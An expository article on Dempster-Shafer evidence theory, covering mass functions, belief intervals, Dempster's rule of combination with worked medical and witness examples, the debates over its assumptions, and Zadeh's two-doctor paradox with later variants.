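# Dempster-Shafer theory, its exclusiveness assumption and the alternatives to Dempster's rule

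## Mass functions, belief intervals and Dempster's rule

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called evidence theory or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for representing uncertain evidence and combining evidence from several sources. Like probability theory, it spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible answers to a question, but it can also assign weight to a group of answers without dividing it among the members. For example, if a witness saw only that a burglar was a man, the theory can assign weight to the men as a group. Engineers and researchers use the framework in robotics, medicine, target tracking, risk analysis, auditing and other fields.

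Dempster-Shafer theory merges evidence with one formula, Dempster's rule of combination. The rule assumes that the possible answers are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and that the sources are reliable and make independent errors. Real problems often violate one of these assumptions, and for some inputs the rule gives conclusions that hardly anyone accepts. Since the late 1970s, researchers have debated whether the rule is wrong or people misapply it, and they have proposed many alternatives.

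### From upper and lower probabilities to degrees of belief

The Harvard statistician Arthur Dempster (1929–2026) worked out the mathematics in the 1960s for a problem in statistical inference. Ronald Fisher had argued that data can sometimes yield probabilities for an unknown quantity without any prior probabilities. Most statisticians were unconvinced. Dempster developed a version of the idea that gives a pair of bounds. In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, Dempster (1967) took a probability measure on one space and carried it to another through a mapping that sends each point to a set of points. Every proposition about the second space then has an upper and a lower probability. The paper also contains a rule for combining sources of information.

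Glenn Shafer, then a doctoral student, heard Dempster lecture at Harvard in the spring of 1971 and spent the summer studying his articles. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that his interest soon moved from statistical inference to the calculus of belief inside Dempster's methods. He found the usual axioms of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances, but not for degrees of belief. He therefore reserved the word "probability" for the objective concept, renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief", and applied the calculus to evidence of any kind. He published *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* in 1976, and the theory has carried both men's names since.

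### Putting weight on sets

An analysis begins with a question that has exactly one correct answer and with a list of candidate answers. Shafer called this list a frame of discernment, or frame, and it is often written Θ. People construct the frame. In an example from Denœux (2021), *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, a frame for a person's state of health might contain only the diseases known to medicine at the time, and doctors could later extend it.

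A mass function m represents one piece of evidence about the question. It assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every subset of the frame, under two constraints:

m(∅) = 0, and the masses m(A) of all subsets A of Θ sum to 1.

The mass m(A) is the weight of evidence that supports the set A but no narrower set. Any set with non-zero mass is a focal set. Many authors call the mass a "basic probability assignment" or "basic belief assignment".

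Denœux explains what the numbers mean with a murder and three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness saw the murderer and can report only that it was a man. The witness is also drunk 20% of the time. If he was sober, the murderer is Peter or John; if he was drunk, his report carries no information. The evidence therefore has two focal sets:

m({Peter, John}) = 0.8, m({Peter, John, Mary}) = 0.2.

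The 0.8 and the 0.2 are ordinary probabilities about whether the witness was sober, not about the suspects. Each possibility, sober or not, corresponds to a set of suspects, which is a simple example of Dempster's 1967 mapping.

The 0.2 on the whole frame is the ignorance mass, m(Θ). It is not evidence for anyone in particular, including Mary. Probability theory has no direct counterpart. It traditionally expresses ignorance by giving every possibility an equal probability, but Denœux objects that these probabilities then depend on how finely the possibilities are described. Two possibilities get 1/2 each, but if the second is split into two variants, the first drops to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about it. A mass of 1 on Θ does not change when possibilities are split.

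A mass function with m(Θ) = 1 is called vacuous and represents a source with no information. At the other extreme, a mass function whose focal sets each contain a single hypothesis is called Bayesian and is an ordinary probability distribution. Specifying a mass function between these extremes can take many values, because a frame of n hypotheses has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 7 for three suspects and more than a million for twenty. Most actual sources put mass on only a few of these subsets.

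### Belief and plausibility

Two numbers summarise how a mass function bears on a proposition A. Belief is the total mass on sets that imply A, and plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all non-empty B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all B that share at least one member with A

In the murder case Bel({Peter, John}) = 0.8 and Pl({Peter, John}) = 1, because the testimony gives no reason to doubt that the murderer is a man. Peter alone has belief 0 and plausibility 1, and Mary has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. Belief does not add up as probability does, since Peter and John have belief 0 each but 0.8 together. The plausibility of A equals 1 minus the belief in its negation. The masses can be recovered from the beliefs in every subset. For a pair such as Peter and John, m({Peter, John}) = Bel({Peter, John}) − Bel({Peter}) − Bel({John}).

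Bel(A) and Pl(A) are usually read as lower and upper bounds on the probability of A. Dividing each mass among the members of its set, in any proportions, gives a probability distribution. Over all such divisions, the lowest probability of A is Bel(A) and the highest is Pl(A). This reading is mathematically exact, but Denœux warns against taking it as the meaning of the theory. In his view, these distributions are a formal by-product, and belief functions are not statements about one true but imprecisely known probability.

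### A probability for placing bets

A pair of bounds may not settle a decision. If one treatment is better whenever the chance of flu exceeds 80%, an interval from 78% to 81% leaves the doctor stuck. The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets proposed keeping two levels apart. People hold beliefs at the credal level, in the form of a belief function. When they must act, they convert it to a probability distribution at the pignistic level, a term that Smets (2013), in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, takes from the Latin *pignus*, a bet. The conversion divides the mass of each set equally among its members:

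BetP(x) = sum of m(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain x,

where |A| is the number of hypotheses in A. For the murder, Peter and John each get 0.8/2 + 0.2/3 = 0.467, and Mary gets 0.2/3 = 0.067.

According to Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Smets converted belief states to probabilities to protect the decision-maker from Dutch books, which are sequences of bets that lose money whatever happens. Bets that follow a probability distribution avoid them. The equal split is the only conversion that meets four requirements Smets set. First, if a random device selects which of two belief states applies, mixing the states and then converting the mixture must give the same probabilities as converting each state and then mixing the results. The names of the hypotheses must also make no difference, impossible hypotheses must get zero probability, and a belief state that is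 already a probability distribution must stay as it is.

The equal split brings back a problem that the ignorance mass had removed, because refining the frame changes the pignistic probabilities. When a set gains members, its mass is divided into more shares. Smets answered that the decision-maker must choose a "betting frame" before converting masses to probabilities. Denœux accepts that this is natural in some applications but objects that in others nothing determines the choice, which people then make without noticing.

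### Combining two sources

Suppose two sources report on the same frame with mass functions m₁ and m₂. If the first points to a set B and the second to a set C, and both are right, the answer lies in the overlap B ∩ C. The conjunctive rule multiplies the two masses and puts the product on that overlap, for every pair of focal sets:

m∩(A) = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A

Some pairs have no overlap. Their products land on the empty set, and their total is the conflict:

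K = m∩(∅) = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅

Dempster's rule, which authors write with the symbol ⊕, throws the conflict away and scales up the remainder until it sums to 1 again:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = m∩(A) / (1 − K) for every non-empty A, and (m₁ ⊕ m₂)(∅) = 0.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, also writes the rule as two operations, a conjunctive sum and a division by 1 − K, where K is the mass on the empty set. Many of the proposed repairs keep the first step and change the second. The conjunctive sum multiplies masses, which treats the sources as independent, and the division amounts to conditioning on the two sources not contradicting each other. If K = 1, every pair of focal sets is contradictory, and the rule gives no answer because the formula divides by zero.

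A medical example shows the whole calculation. Deng and Deng (2014), in *D numbers theory*, describe a patient with fever, rapid breathing and a cough. The candidates are flu (F), bacterial or fungal pneumonia (B) and upper respiratory infection (U). Two doctors report independently. Doctor 1 gives flu 0.7, gives "B or U" 0.2, and leaves 0.1 unknown. Doctor 2 gives flu 0.5, gives pneumonia 0.3, and leaves 0.2 unknown. On the assumption that the illness must be one of the three, the unknown part goes to the whole frame:

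m₁(F) = 0.7, m₁({B, U}) = 0.2, m₁(Θ) = 0.1

m₂(F) = 0.5, m₂(B) = 0.3, m₂(Θ) = 0.2

Each cell of the next table holds the overlap of a row and a column, with the product of their masses.

| | Doctor 2: F, 0.5 | Doctor 2: B, 0.3 | Doctor 2: Θ, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: F, 0.7 | F, 0.35 | ∅, 0.21 | F, 0.14 |
| Doctor 1: {B, U}, 0.2 | ∅, 0.10 | B, 0.06 | {B, U}, 0.04 |
| Doctor 1: Θ, 0.1 | F, 0.05 | B, 0.03 | Θ, 0.02 |

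Two cells are empty, so K = 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.31. Both of them depend on the assumption that a patient with flu does not also have pneumonia or another respiratory infection. The other seven cells sum to 0.69, and division by 0.69 gives the combined masses:

- m(F) = (0.35 + 0.14 + 0.05) / 0.69 = 0.7826
- m(B) = (0.06 + 0.03) / 0.69 = 0.1304
- m({B, U}) = 0.04 / 0.69 = 0.0580
- m(Θ) = 0.02 / 0.69 = 0.0290

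Deng and Deng stop at these four masses. The belief intervals and betting probabilities below follow from them by the definitions above.

| | Doctor 1, Bel to Pl | Doctor 2, Bel to Pl | Combined, Bel to Pl | Combined, pignistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7826 to 0.8116 | 0.792 |
| Pneumonia | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1304 to 0.2174 | 0.169 |
| Upper respiratory infection | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.0870 | 0.039 |

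The combined belief in flu is higher than either doctor's own figure, partly because both doctors lean towards flu and partly because the rule discards the 0.31 of conflict and rescales the rest. Before rescaling, flu has a mass of 0.54, which is less than Doctor 1 alone gave it. Rescaling raises this to 0.78. The ignorance mass falls from the doctors' 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.029.

The pignistic probability of flu is 0.7826 plus a third of the 0.029 ignorance mass, or about 0.792. If a specialist now divided upper respiratory infection into two varieties, flu would get only a quarter of the ignorance mass and fall to 0.790, while upper respiratory infection as a whole would rise from 0.039 to 0.053. The evidence and the belief intervals would not change. Denœux's review cites a theorem by Wilson that, over all possible refinements, pignistic expectations stay between the lower and upper expectations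 implied by the belief function. The pignistic probability of flu must therefore stay between 0.7826 and 0.8116.

### How the rule behaves

The order of combination makes no difference. Swapping two sources obviously leaves the products unchanged. Regrouping three or more is less obvious, and Denœux proves that it is harmless with a fourth way of writing down a mass function, the commonality Q(A), which is the total mass on sets that contain all of A. Under Dempster's rule commonalities simply multiply, up to one constant for all non-empty sets:

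Q(A) = Q₁(A) × Q₂(A) / (1 − K)

A product of numbers does not depend on their order, so neither does the combined result.

Suppose that a laboratory test excludes flu after the two doctors have reported. The test is a third source, with mass 1 on {B, U}. Combining it with the doctors' joint result gives pneumonia 0.6 and {B, U} 0.4. If the test is instead combined with each doctor's report first, Doctor 1 has mass 1 on {B, U}, and Doctor 2 has 0.6 on pneumonia and 0.4 on {B, U}. Combining those two gives the same result. An analyst can therefore process evidence as it arrives and keep only the running result. The theory also conditions on new information in this way, by combining the existing masses with a source that puts mass 1 on a set. When the existing masses are all on single hypotheses, this reduces to ordinary conditional probability.

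Adding a source that has no information leaves the combined result unchanged. Such a source puts all its mass on Θ, and the intersection of any set with Θ is the set itself, so each product is the old mass times 1. A third doctor with no opinion therefore leaves the flu result as it was, but one who assigns one third to each disease changes it, because an even spread of belief is a definite opinion in this theory. Her masses are all on single diseases, so every nonempty intersection is also a single disease. The combined masses become flu 0.727, pneumonia 0.195 and upper respiratory infection 0.078, with none left on larger sets.

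When all sources put their masses on single hypotheses, the rule becomes a normalised product:

m(x) = m₁(x) × m₂(x) / (sum of m₁(y) × m₂(y) over all y in Θ)

If one doctor gave flu, pneumonia and upper respiratory infection 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gave them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the products would be 0.35, 0.06 and 0.02. These sum to 0.43, so normalizing would give flu 0.814, pneumonia 0.140 and upper respiratory infection 0.047. The conflict is 0.57, compared with 0.31 in the original example, even though the doctors' opinions look much alike. Mass on a single hypothesis conflicts with mass on any other single hypothesis, while mass on larger sets avoids some of this conflict because the sets can overlap.

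For every mass function, a similar product holds for the plausibilities of single hypotheses. In the flu example the doctors' plausibilities for flu are 0.8 and 0.7, and 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.69 = 0.8116, the value in the table. The time needed for the full combination can grow exponentially with the size of the frame, while the time needed to multiply plausibilities grows in proportion to it. Denœux points out that someone who wants only the most plausible hypothesis never needs the combined masses.

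In the seventeenth century, long before the theory, Bishop George Hooper gave a rule for two independent witnesses who testify to the same event. If their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, both are unreliable with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the event has support 0.92. Shafer identifies Hooper's formula as a simple instance of Dempster's rule, in which both mass functions put some mass on the same set and the rest on Θ, so there is no conflict.

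Because Dempster's rule multiplies masses, a hypothesis that has plausibility 0 for one source also has combined plausibility 0, however much mass the other source puts on it. In the flu example, the masses of 0.1 and 0.2 on the whole frame prevent this by keeping the plausibility of every disease above zero for both doctors. In Lotfi Zadeh's well-known objection to the rule, the two doctors put no mass on the whole frame.

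## What Dempster's rule assumes and how it has been justified

Zadeh's example counts against Dempster's rule only if the two doctors meet the conditions that the rule requires of its inputs. Those conditions are easiest to see in Dempster's own derivation, which uses each one at a particular step.

### Dempster's construction

In his 1967 paper, Dempster treats every source like the witness in the murder case, who was either sober or drunk. Each source has possible states with ordinary probabilities, and a mapping Γ links each state to a set of hypotheses. The mass of a set is the total probability of the states that map to it.

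In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer supposes that Betty tells him a tree fell on his car, and that in his experience 90% of witnesses like her are reliable. The state "reliable" maps to {fell}, which gives a belief of 0.9 that the tree fell, while the state "unreliable" maps to the whole frame, {fell, did not fall}.

Suppose now that a second witness, Sally, says that no tree fell, and that she is reliable with probability 0.8. Dempster's construction combines the two in three steps:

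1. List every pair of states and give each pair the product of the two probabilities.
2. Map each pair to the overlap of the two sets of hypotheses.
3. Delete the pairs whose overlap is empty, and rescale the rest so that they sum to 1.

| Betty | Sally | Product | Overlap | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | reliable | 0.72 | empty | 0 |
| reliable | unreliable | 0.18 | fell | 0.643 |
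| unreliable | reliable | 0.08 | did not fall | 0.286 |
| unreliable | unreliable | 0.02 | whole frame | 0.071 |

The last column gives the masses from Dempster's rule, with K = 0.72. The rule therefore applies ordinary probability to the states of the sources, then translates the result into statements about the hypotheses.

### Where the four conditions enter

The mapping Γ requires sources to be reliable in the sense that their possible failures are included among their states with the right probabilities, as Betty's are. A source may therefore be fallible. If 0.9 is higher than Betty's record supports, the masses are wrong before they are combined. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, adds that the masses must also express what the source meant, which they may not do when an engineer turns a physician's opinion into numbers.

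Step 1 requires distinct sources, because multiplying the probabilities treats the states as independent. Dempster admits that the real-world meaning of independence is harder to describe than its mathematical definition. His test is whether the sources' errors are independent. People who draw on overlapping experiences fail it, while repeated measurements by one observer on one instrument may pass. If someone counted Betty's testimony twice, the rule would raise the belief from 0.9 to 0.99 without any new evidence.

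Daniel is stricter. He accepts an X-ray and a laboratory test as independent but not two X-rays from the same session, and he treats several sensors that measure one characteristic as fully dependent, even if none influences another. Dempster's construction does not support the claim about sensors, because the probabilities in step 1 belong to the states of the sensors, so two sensors that fail independently count as independent. Daniel is right that identical masses do not indicate dependence. A forecast, a postcard and a newspaper photograph might all suggest that Brest was sunny on 1 April 1910, and might yield identical masses, without sharing any source of error.

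Step 2 requires exclusive hypotheses because it intersects sets of labels and treats an empty intersection as a contradiction. "A tree fell" and "no tree fell" contradict each other, but flu and pneumonia don't, since one patient can have both.

Step 3 deletes pairs with an empty overlap, which is safe only if the frame is exhaustive. If the true answer could lie outside the frame, a deleted pair may be the actual one. Shafer denies that the theory itself assumes exhaustiveness. In his view, the analyst decides whether the frame is exhaustive when drawing it up, and can include an element that no item of evidence counts against. The sets then always overlap, so nothing needs rescaling.

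### Wilson's objection

The computer scientist Nic Wilson objects to the order of these steps in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013, first presented in 1993). Step 1 treats the states of the sources as independent, but Step 3 uses the fact that some pairs of states cannot occur together, which is a form of dependence. Wilson argues that anyone who knows about this dependence should not have assumed independence.

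Once both witnesses have spoken, they cannot both be reliable, so their probabilities of being reliable can sum to at most 1. The starting values, 0.9 and 0.8, sum to 1.7. At least one of them has to change, and the axioms of probability alone do not determine how. Dempster's rule lowers Betty's to 0.643 and Sally's to 0.286. A justification of the rule has to explain why these revisions are right, and repeating that the witnesses were independent is not enough.

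### Randomly chosen codes

Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, had already described a situation where it makes sense to assume independence first and condition afterwards. Someone draws a code at random from a list, encodes a true message with it and sends the result. The receiver knows the codes and the chance of drawing each one, but not which code the sender drew.

*Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013, originally from 1987) describes a spy who tries to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn, and who may fail to. She uses code 1 with chance 1/3 and code 2 with chance 2/3, and her message reads BANANA. This means "could not find out" in code 1 and "no attack" in code 2. The receiver therefore has a mass of 2/3 on "no attack" and 1/3 on the whole frame.

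A second agent might now send a message of her own, after drawing a code independently. Suppose that it decodes to "attack" with chance 1/2 and to "could not find out" with chance 1/2. The argument for Dempster's rule then runs as follows:

1. The two draws are independent physical events, so each pair of codes has the product of the two chances.
2. The receiver decodes both messages with every pair of codes. One pair, with chance 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, yields "no attack" from one agent and "attack" from the other.
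3. Both agents sent true messages, so they cannot have used that pair. The receiver has learned something about draws that have already taken place, and conditions on it in the ordinary way.
4. The remaining chances are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Rescaling gives 1/2 to "no attack", 1/4 to "attack" and 1/4 to the whole frame.

This answers Wilson's objection for coded messages, because the draws were independent and the incompatibility became known only when the messages arrived. Wilson accepts that the story leads to the two-stage procedure.

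Besides independent draws, Shafer requires that the senders do not choose their messages in a systematically misleading way, for example by exploiting knowledge of the codes. He illustrates this with the three prisoners puzzle. One of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, and Art gives each a probability of 1/3. He persuades a guard, who may not reveal Art's own fate, to name a prisoner who will be released. The guard names Carl. If Art combines his probabilities with a mass of 1 on {Art, Bob}, his own probability of execution rises to 1/2. It would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob, so Art could have predicted the increase before asking. The combination is misleading because the guard always leaves Art in the set of prisoners who might be executed. If the guard chooses at random between Bob and Carl when Art is the one to be executed, the correct probability for Art remains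 1/3.

The codes justify the rule only for evidence that resembles them. Shafer concedes that real evidence seldom or never consists of coded messages. He offers the codes as a standard of comparison, and notes that Bayesians likewise compare their evidence to games with known chances, which are also rare. Wilson objects that it is often very hard to say whether evidence resembles a random code, and that it may also be very hard to judge whether two such codes are independent. *Combining Unreliable Pieces of Evidence* (1995) calls the rule invalid because using it brings in unrealistic assumptions unnoticed.

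The codes also limit the kind of probability the rule can use. Betty's 90% comes from witnesses who spoke on all sorts of subjects, and it bears on a fallen tree only on this occasion. Shafer calls such a link between states and hypotheses transitory. When a random draw determines the answer, as when a lottery picks the prisoner, the link is permanent. He rules out combining belief functions if more than one has a permanent link, because two random draws cannot both determine the same fact.

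Laskey questions the masses even for coded messages. A Bayesian would also ask how likely each finding was before the message arrived. If the prior odds of "no attack" against "could not find out" are a to 1, BANANA changes them to 2a to 1. The masses of 2/3 and 1/3 match these odds only when the two findings were equally likely beforehand (a = 1). She then alters code 1 so that BANANA stands for both "no attack" and "could not find out". The belief function stays the same, since code 1 still leaves the question open, but the posterior odds become 3a to 1. With equal priors, the probability that the spy found "no attack" rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

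A defender can reply that the altered code falls outside Shafer's story, in which every code decodes the message in only one way, or that nobody has prior probabilities for the spy's findings. The second reply is more important, but it fails when an analyst has grounds for such priors, because the analyst then loses information by using the masses alone.

### Wilson's theorem

Wilson's own justification does without a story. He takes the pairs of states and their overlaps as given, and asks how to assign probabilities to the pairs, or to longer combinations when there are more than two sources. He sets out two constraints and two assumptions:

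- A combination of states whose sets have no hypothesis in common gets probability 0.
- A combination that includes a state of probability 0 gets probability 0.
- Assumption (A): deleting a state from one source and rescaling has the same effect before combination as after it.
- Assumption (B): if one source has two states, every other source is certain, and nothing conflicts, then the two states keep their probabilities.

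Dempster's rule is the only one that satisfies all four, provided that the sources are not in total conflict.

The flu example from Deng and Deng illustrates (A). Doctor 1 has a mass of 0.1 on the whole frame. Deleting this mass before combining leaves 0.778 on flu and 0.222 on {B, U}. Combining these with Doctor 2's masses gives flu 0.831, pneumonia 0.102 and {B, U} 0.068. Combining first and then deleting the products that came from the 0.1 gives the same three numbers.

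In outline, the proof uses (A) to delete everything except two combinations that differ in the state of a single source. Assumption (B) then fixes the ratio of their probabilities at the value Dempster's rule gives. If every source has some mass on the whole frame, a chain of such one-step changes connects all the possible combinations, so all the ratios agree with Dempster's rule. If a source has no such mass, Wilson adds some and uses (A) to remove it again.

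Anyone who accepts an exclusive and exhaustive frame can hardly reject the two constraints, but both assumptions are open to challenge. Wilson himself calls (A) rather strong and says it is not clear to him when it should hold.

He defends (B) by asking why certain evidence should change the probabilities of states that it does not contradict. A Bayesian can answer that evidence may be compatible with two states and still fit one of them better. In Denœux's murder case, the witness is sober with probability 0.8, which points to Peter or John, and drunk with probability 0.2, which leaves all three suspects possible. Suppose that an alibi clears John. It contradicts neither state, so (B) keeps the probability of sobriety at 0.8. But if each state's probability is spread evenly over its suspects, the alibi removes half of the 0.8 and only a third of the 0.2. This leaves 0.4 and 0.133, which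 puts the probability of sobriety at 0.75. To keep (B), a defender has to refuse to spread the probabilities in this way, and Laskey's example depends on the same refusal.

The theorem is still useful to someone who doubts the assumptions in general. Its proof needs only two operations, deleting focal sets and adding mass on the whole frame, so it also works within any class of belief functions closed under them. One such class contains the sources that, like Betty and Sally, put mass on a single set and the rest on the frame. Ordinary probability distributions do not form such a class, because when mass is added on the frame the result is no longer a probability distribution. Wilson had already argued that the rule is unreasonable for some probability distributions. The case for the rule is therefore stronger for fallible testimony than for probability distributions.

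Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, offer another justification, based on the principle of committing to no more than the evidence requires. It applies to the conjunctive rule, which leaves the conflict on the empty set, so it does not by itself support the rescaling.

### Wang's inconsistency argument

In *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, published in 1994, Wang (2013) argues that the theory contradicts itself by claiming both that probability functions are special cases of belief functions and that Dempster's rule correctly combines belief functions from distinct evidence.

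His argument uses a hypothesis H and a long series of independent outcomes, some for H and some against. Shafer's 1976 book measures the strength of evidence by a weight w, and evidence of weight w for a single hypothesis gives it a belief of 1 − e^(−w). Under Dempster's rule, the weights of distinct items add up. If the total weights for and against H are w⁺ and w⁻, then

Bel(H) = (e^(w⁺) − 1) / (e^(w⁺) + e^(w⁻) − 1)

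Pl(H) = e^(w⁺) / (e^(w⁺) + e^(w⁻) − 1)

Suppose that 60% of the outcomes favour H, and that each outcome alone would justify a belief of 0.1 in the side it favours. The formulas give:

| Outcomes | For H | Bel(H) | Pl(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.366 | 0.782 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.891 | 0.893 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When evidence is plentiful, belief and plausibility converge, as they should, but to 1 rather than 0.6. In general they converge to 0 or 1, depending on which side has more weight, or to 0.5 if the two sides balance. Yet Shafer's book defines the chance of H as the limiting proportion of favourable outcomes and adopts that chance as the degree of belief.

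Wang concludes that the theory has to drop one of four assertions: the definition of chance as a limiting proportion, the use of chances as degrees of belief, the addition of weights, or Dempster's rule. He finds it most plausible to drop the use of chances as degrees of belief, but objects that chances of 0.51 and 0.99 then both lead to a belief of 1. His own proposal replaces the rule. After w outcomes, of which w⁺ are favourable, he uses the interval from w⁺/(w + 1) to (w⁺ + 1)/(w + 1). Six favourable outcomes in ten give 6/11 to 7/11, and the interval shrinks towards the true proportion as outcomes accumulate.

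The contradiction arises because H is used in two senses. If H is a fixed fact and each outcome is weak, independent evidence about it, then 600 outcomes for H and 400 against should produce near certainty, as they would in a Bayesian analysis. If H is a recurring event, such as a coin landing heads, the tosses are evidence about the coin's chance of heads, and the frame should list the possible values of that chance.

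Dempster had already analysed sampling in this second way. He gives each member of a population a hidden number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a member produces a favourable outcome if its number is no greater than the unknown proportion p. Each outcome therefore gives a lower or upper bound on p. After six favourable outcomes in ten, these bounds are compatible only if the six favourable members have the six smallest hidden numbers. That happens in one of 210 arrangements, so the rule discards 99.5% of the product mass. The remaining mass places p between the sixth and seventh smallest of ten uniform numbers.

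The belief that the next outcome will be favourable is therefore 6/11, and the plausibility is 7/11. These are Wang's bounds, and Dempster's rule produces them when the frame consists of the possible values of p. As the sample grows, both approach the true proportion. Wang considers putting the possible chances into the frame, but objects that the analyst would need a finite list of them at the start. That objection fails because Dempster's p ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

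A related objection concerns known chances. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects Dempster's rule because, when two sources agree on a coin's bias, the rule produces a stronger bias than either reported. If both say that the chance of heads is 0.6, the rule gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. Shafer's ban on combining two permanent links excludes this case, since both sources describe the same random process. Under this ban, however, an analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone whether Dempster's rule applies, because a mass function of 0.6 and 0.4 looks the same whether it reports a known chance or the reading of an ambiguous message.

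## Zadeh's two doctors and other counterintuitive results

Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded fuzzy set theory, raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in a memorandum of 1979. Two doctors examine the same patient, who has a brain tumour (T), meningitis (M) or a concussion (C). Doctor 1 is almost sure of a tumour, and Doctor 2 is almost sure of a concussion. Each leaves one hundredth for meningitis:

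m₁(T) = 0.99, m₁(M) = 0.01

m₂(C) = 0.99, m₂(M) = 0.01

Neither doctor puts mass on a larger set, so both mass functions are ordinary probability distributions. Their products are:

| | Doctor 2: C, 0.99 | Doctor 2: M, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: T, 0.99 | ∅, 0.9801 | ∅, 0.0099 |
| Doctor 1: M, 0.01 | ∅, 0.0099 | M, 0.0001 |

The conflict is K = 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 is on meningitis, and dividing it by 1 − K gives 1. According to Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has the one disease that both doctors thought very unlikely. Later authors often use 0.9 and 0.1, or make the tumour the shared diagnosis, which doesn't change the problem.

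The size of the small masses makes no difference. In *DSmT*, an outline of their rival theory, Dezert and Smarandache let the doctors give the shared diagnosis any positive masses ε₁ and ε₂. The surviving product and 1 − K both equal ε₁ε₂, so the combined mass is always 1. The rule returns that diagnosis with certainty whether the doctors give it one part in a million or one half. If either doctor gives it zero, K = 1 and the rule is undefined.

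The result is easier to accept when Doctor 1 assigns masses of one half each to tumour and meningitis, and Doctor 2 does the same for concussion and meningitis. If Doctor 1 is right to exclude concussion and Doctor 2 is right to exclude tumour, only meningitis is left. Dezert and Smarandache still object to treating meningitis as certain, and prefer a rule that gives it 1/4 and spreads the rest over the three pairs of diseases.

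The same elimination happens with masses of 0.01, but it requires a coincidence. In Dempster's construction, each doctor's evidence has a probability of only 0.01 of pointing to meningitis, so the probability that both point to it is 0.0001. The rule assumes that this has happened, because every other pair of states is contradictory. Most people who heard the two reports would sooner suspect that one doctor had made a mistake, but the two mass functions don't allow for that possibility.

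### What the last hundredth means

A doctor who assigns 0.01 to meningitis may slightly suspect it, or may only want to leave room for error. In the second case, the doctor should put the 0.01 on the whole frame, Θ. The next table shows the result of Dempster's rule in each case.

| | K | T | M | C | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctors put 0.01 on meningitis | 0.9999 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor 1 puts it on Θ | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
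| Doctor 2 puts it on Θ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Both put it on Θ | 0.9801 | 0.4975 | 0 | 0.4975 | 0.005 |

When only Doctor 1 makes the change, the result is exactly Doctor 2's opinion. Doctor 2 assigns plausibility 0 to a tumour, which eliminates Doctor 1's 0.99, and Doctor 1's remaining mass, on ignorance, has no effect on the combination. When both make the change, neither excludes the other's diagnosis, and the rule returns a tie between tumour and concussion. Meningitis then has belief 0 and plausibility 0.005. The change moves only 0.01 of a doctor's mass, but depending on who makes it, the rule can favour meningitis, concussion or tumour, or return a tie.

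An even smaller reservation is enough to prevent the original result. If both doctors keep 0.01 on meningitis but move 0.001 from their leading diagnosis to Θ, tumour and concussion get 0.471 each, and meningitis gets 0.057. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade showed in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions* (1985) that a value of zero and a very small value may lead to very different results under Dempster's rule.

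*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) gives a similar example of two disagreeing doctors and explicitly assumes that the doctors are infallible and that the patient has exactly one of the diseases. Dempster's rule gives the correct answer under these assumptions. The answer looks absurd because readers know that real doctors are fallible and tend to apply that knowledge to the example, even though the masses do not express it.

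### A doctor who makes no difference

In Zadeh's example, one might blame the extreme conflict and decide to use the rule only when K is low. Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, answer this with a case in which K can take almost any value. The frame contains three diseases A, B and C, where C is now any third disease, and the doctors report:

m₁(A) = a, m₁(A or B) = 1 − a

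m₂(A or B) = b₁, m₂(C) = b₂, m₂(Θ) = 1 − b₁ − b₂

Doctor 2's masses on "A or B" and on Θ both leave Doctor 1's sets as they are, because those sets lie inside "A or B". Only the mass on C causes conflict:

- A gets a × (1 − b₂)
- "A or B" gets (1 − a) × (1 − b₂)
- the empty set gets b₂, so K = b₂

Dividing by 1 − b₂ gives A the mass a and "A or B" the mass 1 − a. This is exactly Doctor 1's report, for every b₁ and every b₂ below 1. Doctor 2's definite opinion has no effect on the result, whether the mass on C is 0.05 or 0.95. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of one source over another.

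Doctor 1 put all the mass on sets that exclude C, so the plausibility of C was 0 before the reports were combined. Restricting Doctor 2's report to A and B removes the mass on C and turns both "A or B" and Θ into "A or B". After rescaling, Doctor 2 has a mass of 1 on "A or B", which Doctor 1 had already accepted. Doctor 2's report contains no other evidence for choosing between A and B, so it cannot change the result.

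Tchamova and Dezert consider this explanation but reject it. They argue that Doctor 1 has only partial knowledge, so the exclusion of C is conditional on that knowledge and should not bind Doctor 2. They add that the doctors are assumed to be equally reliable, so the rule should give their opinions equal weight.

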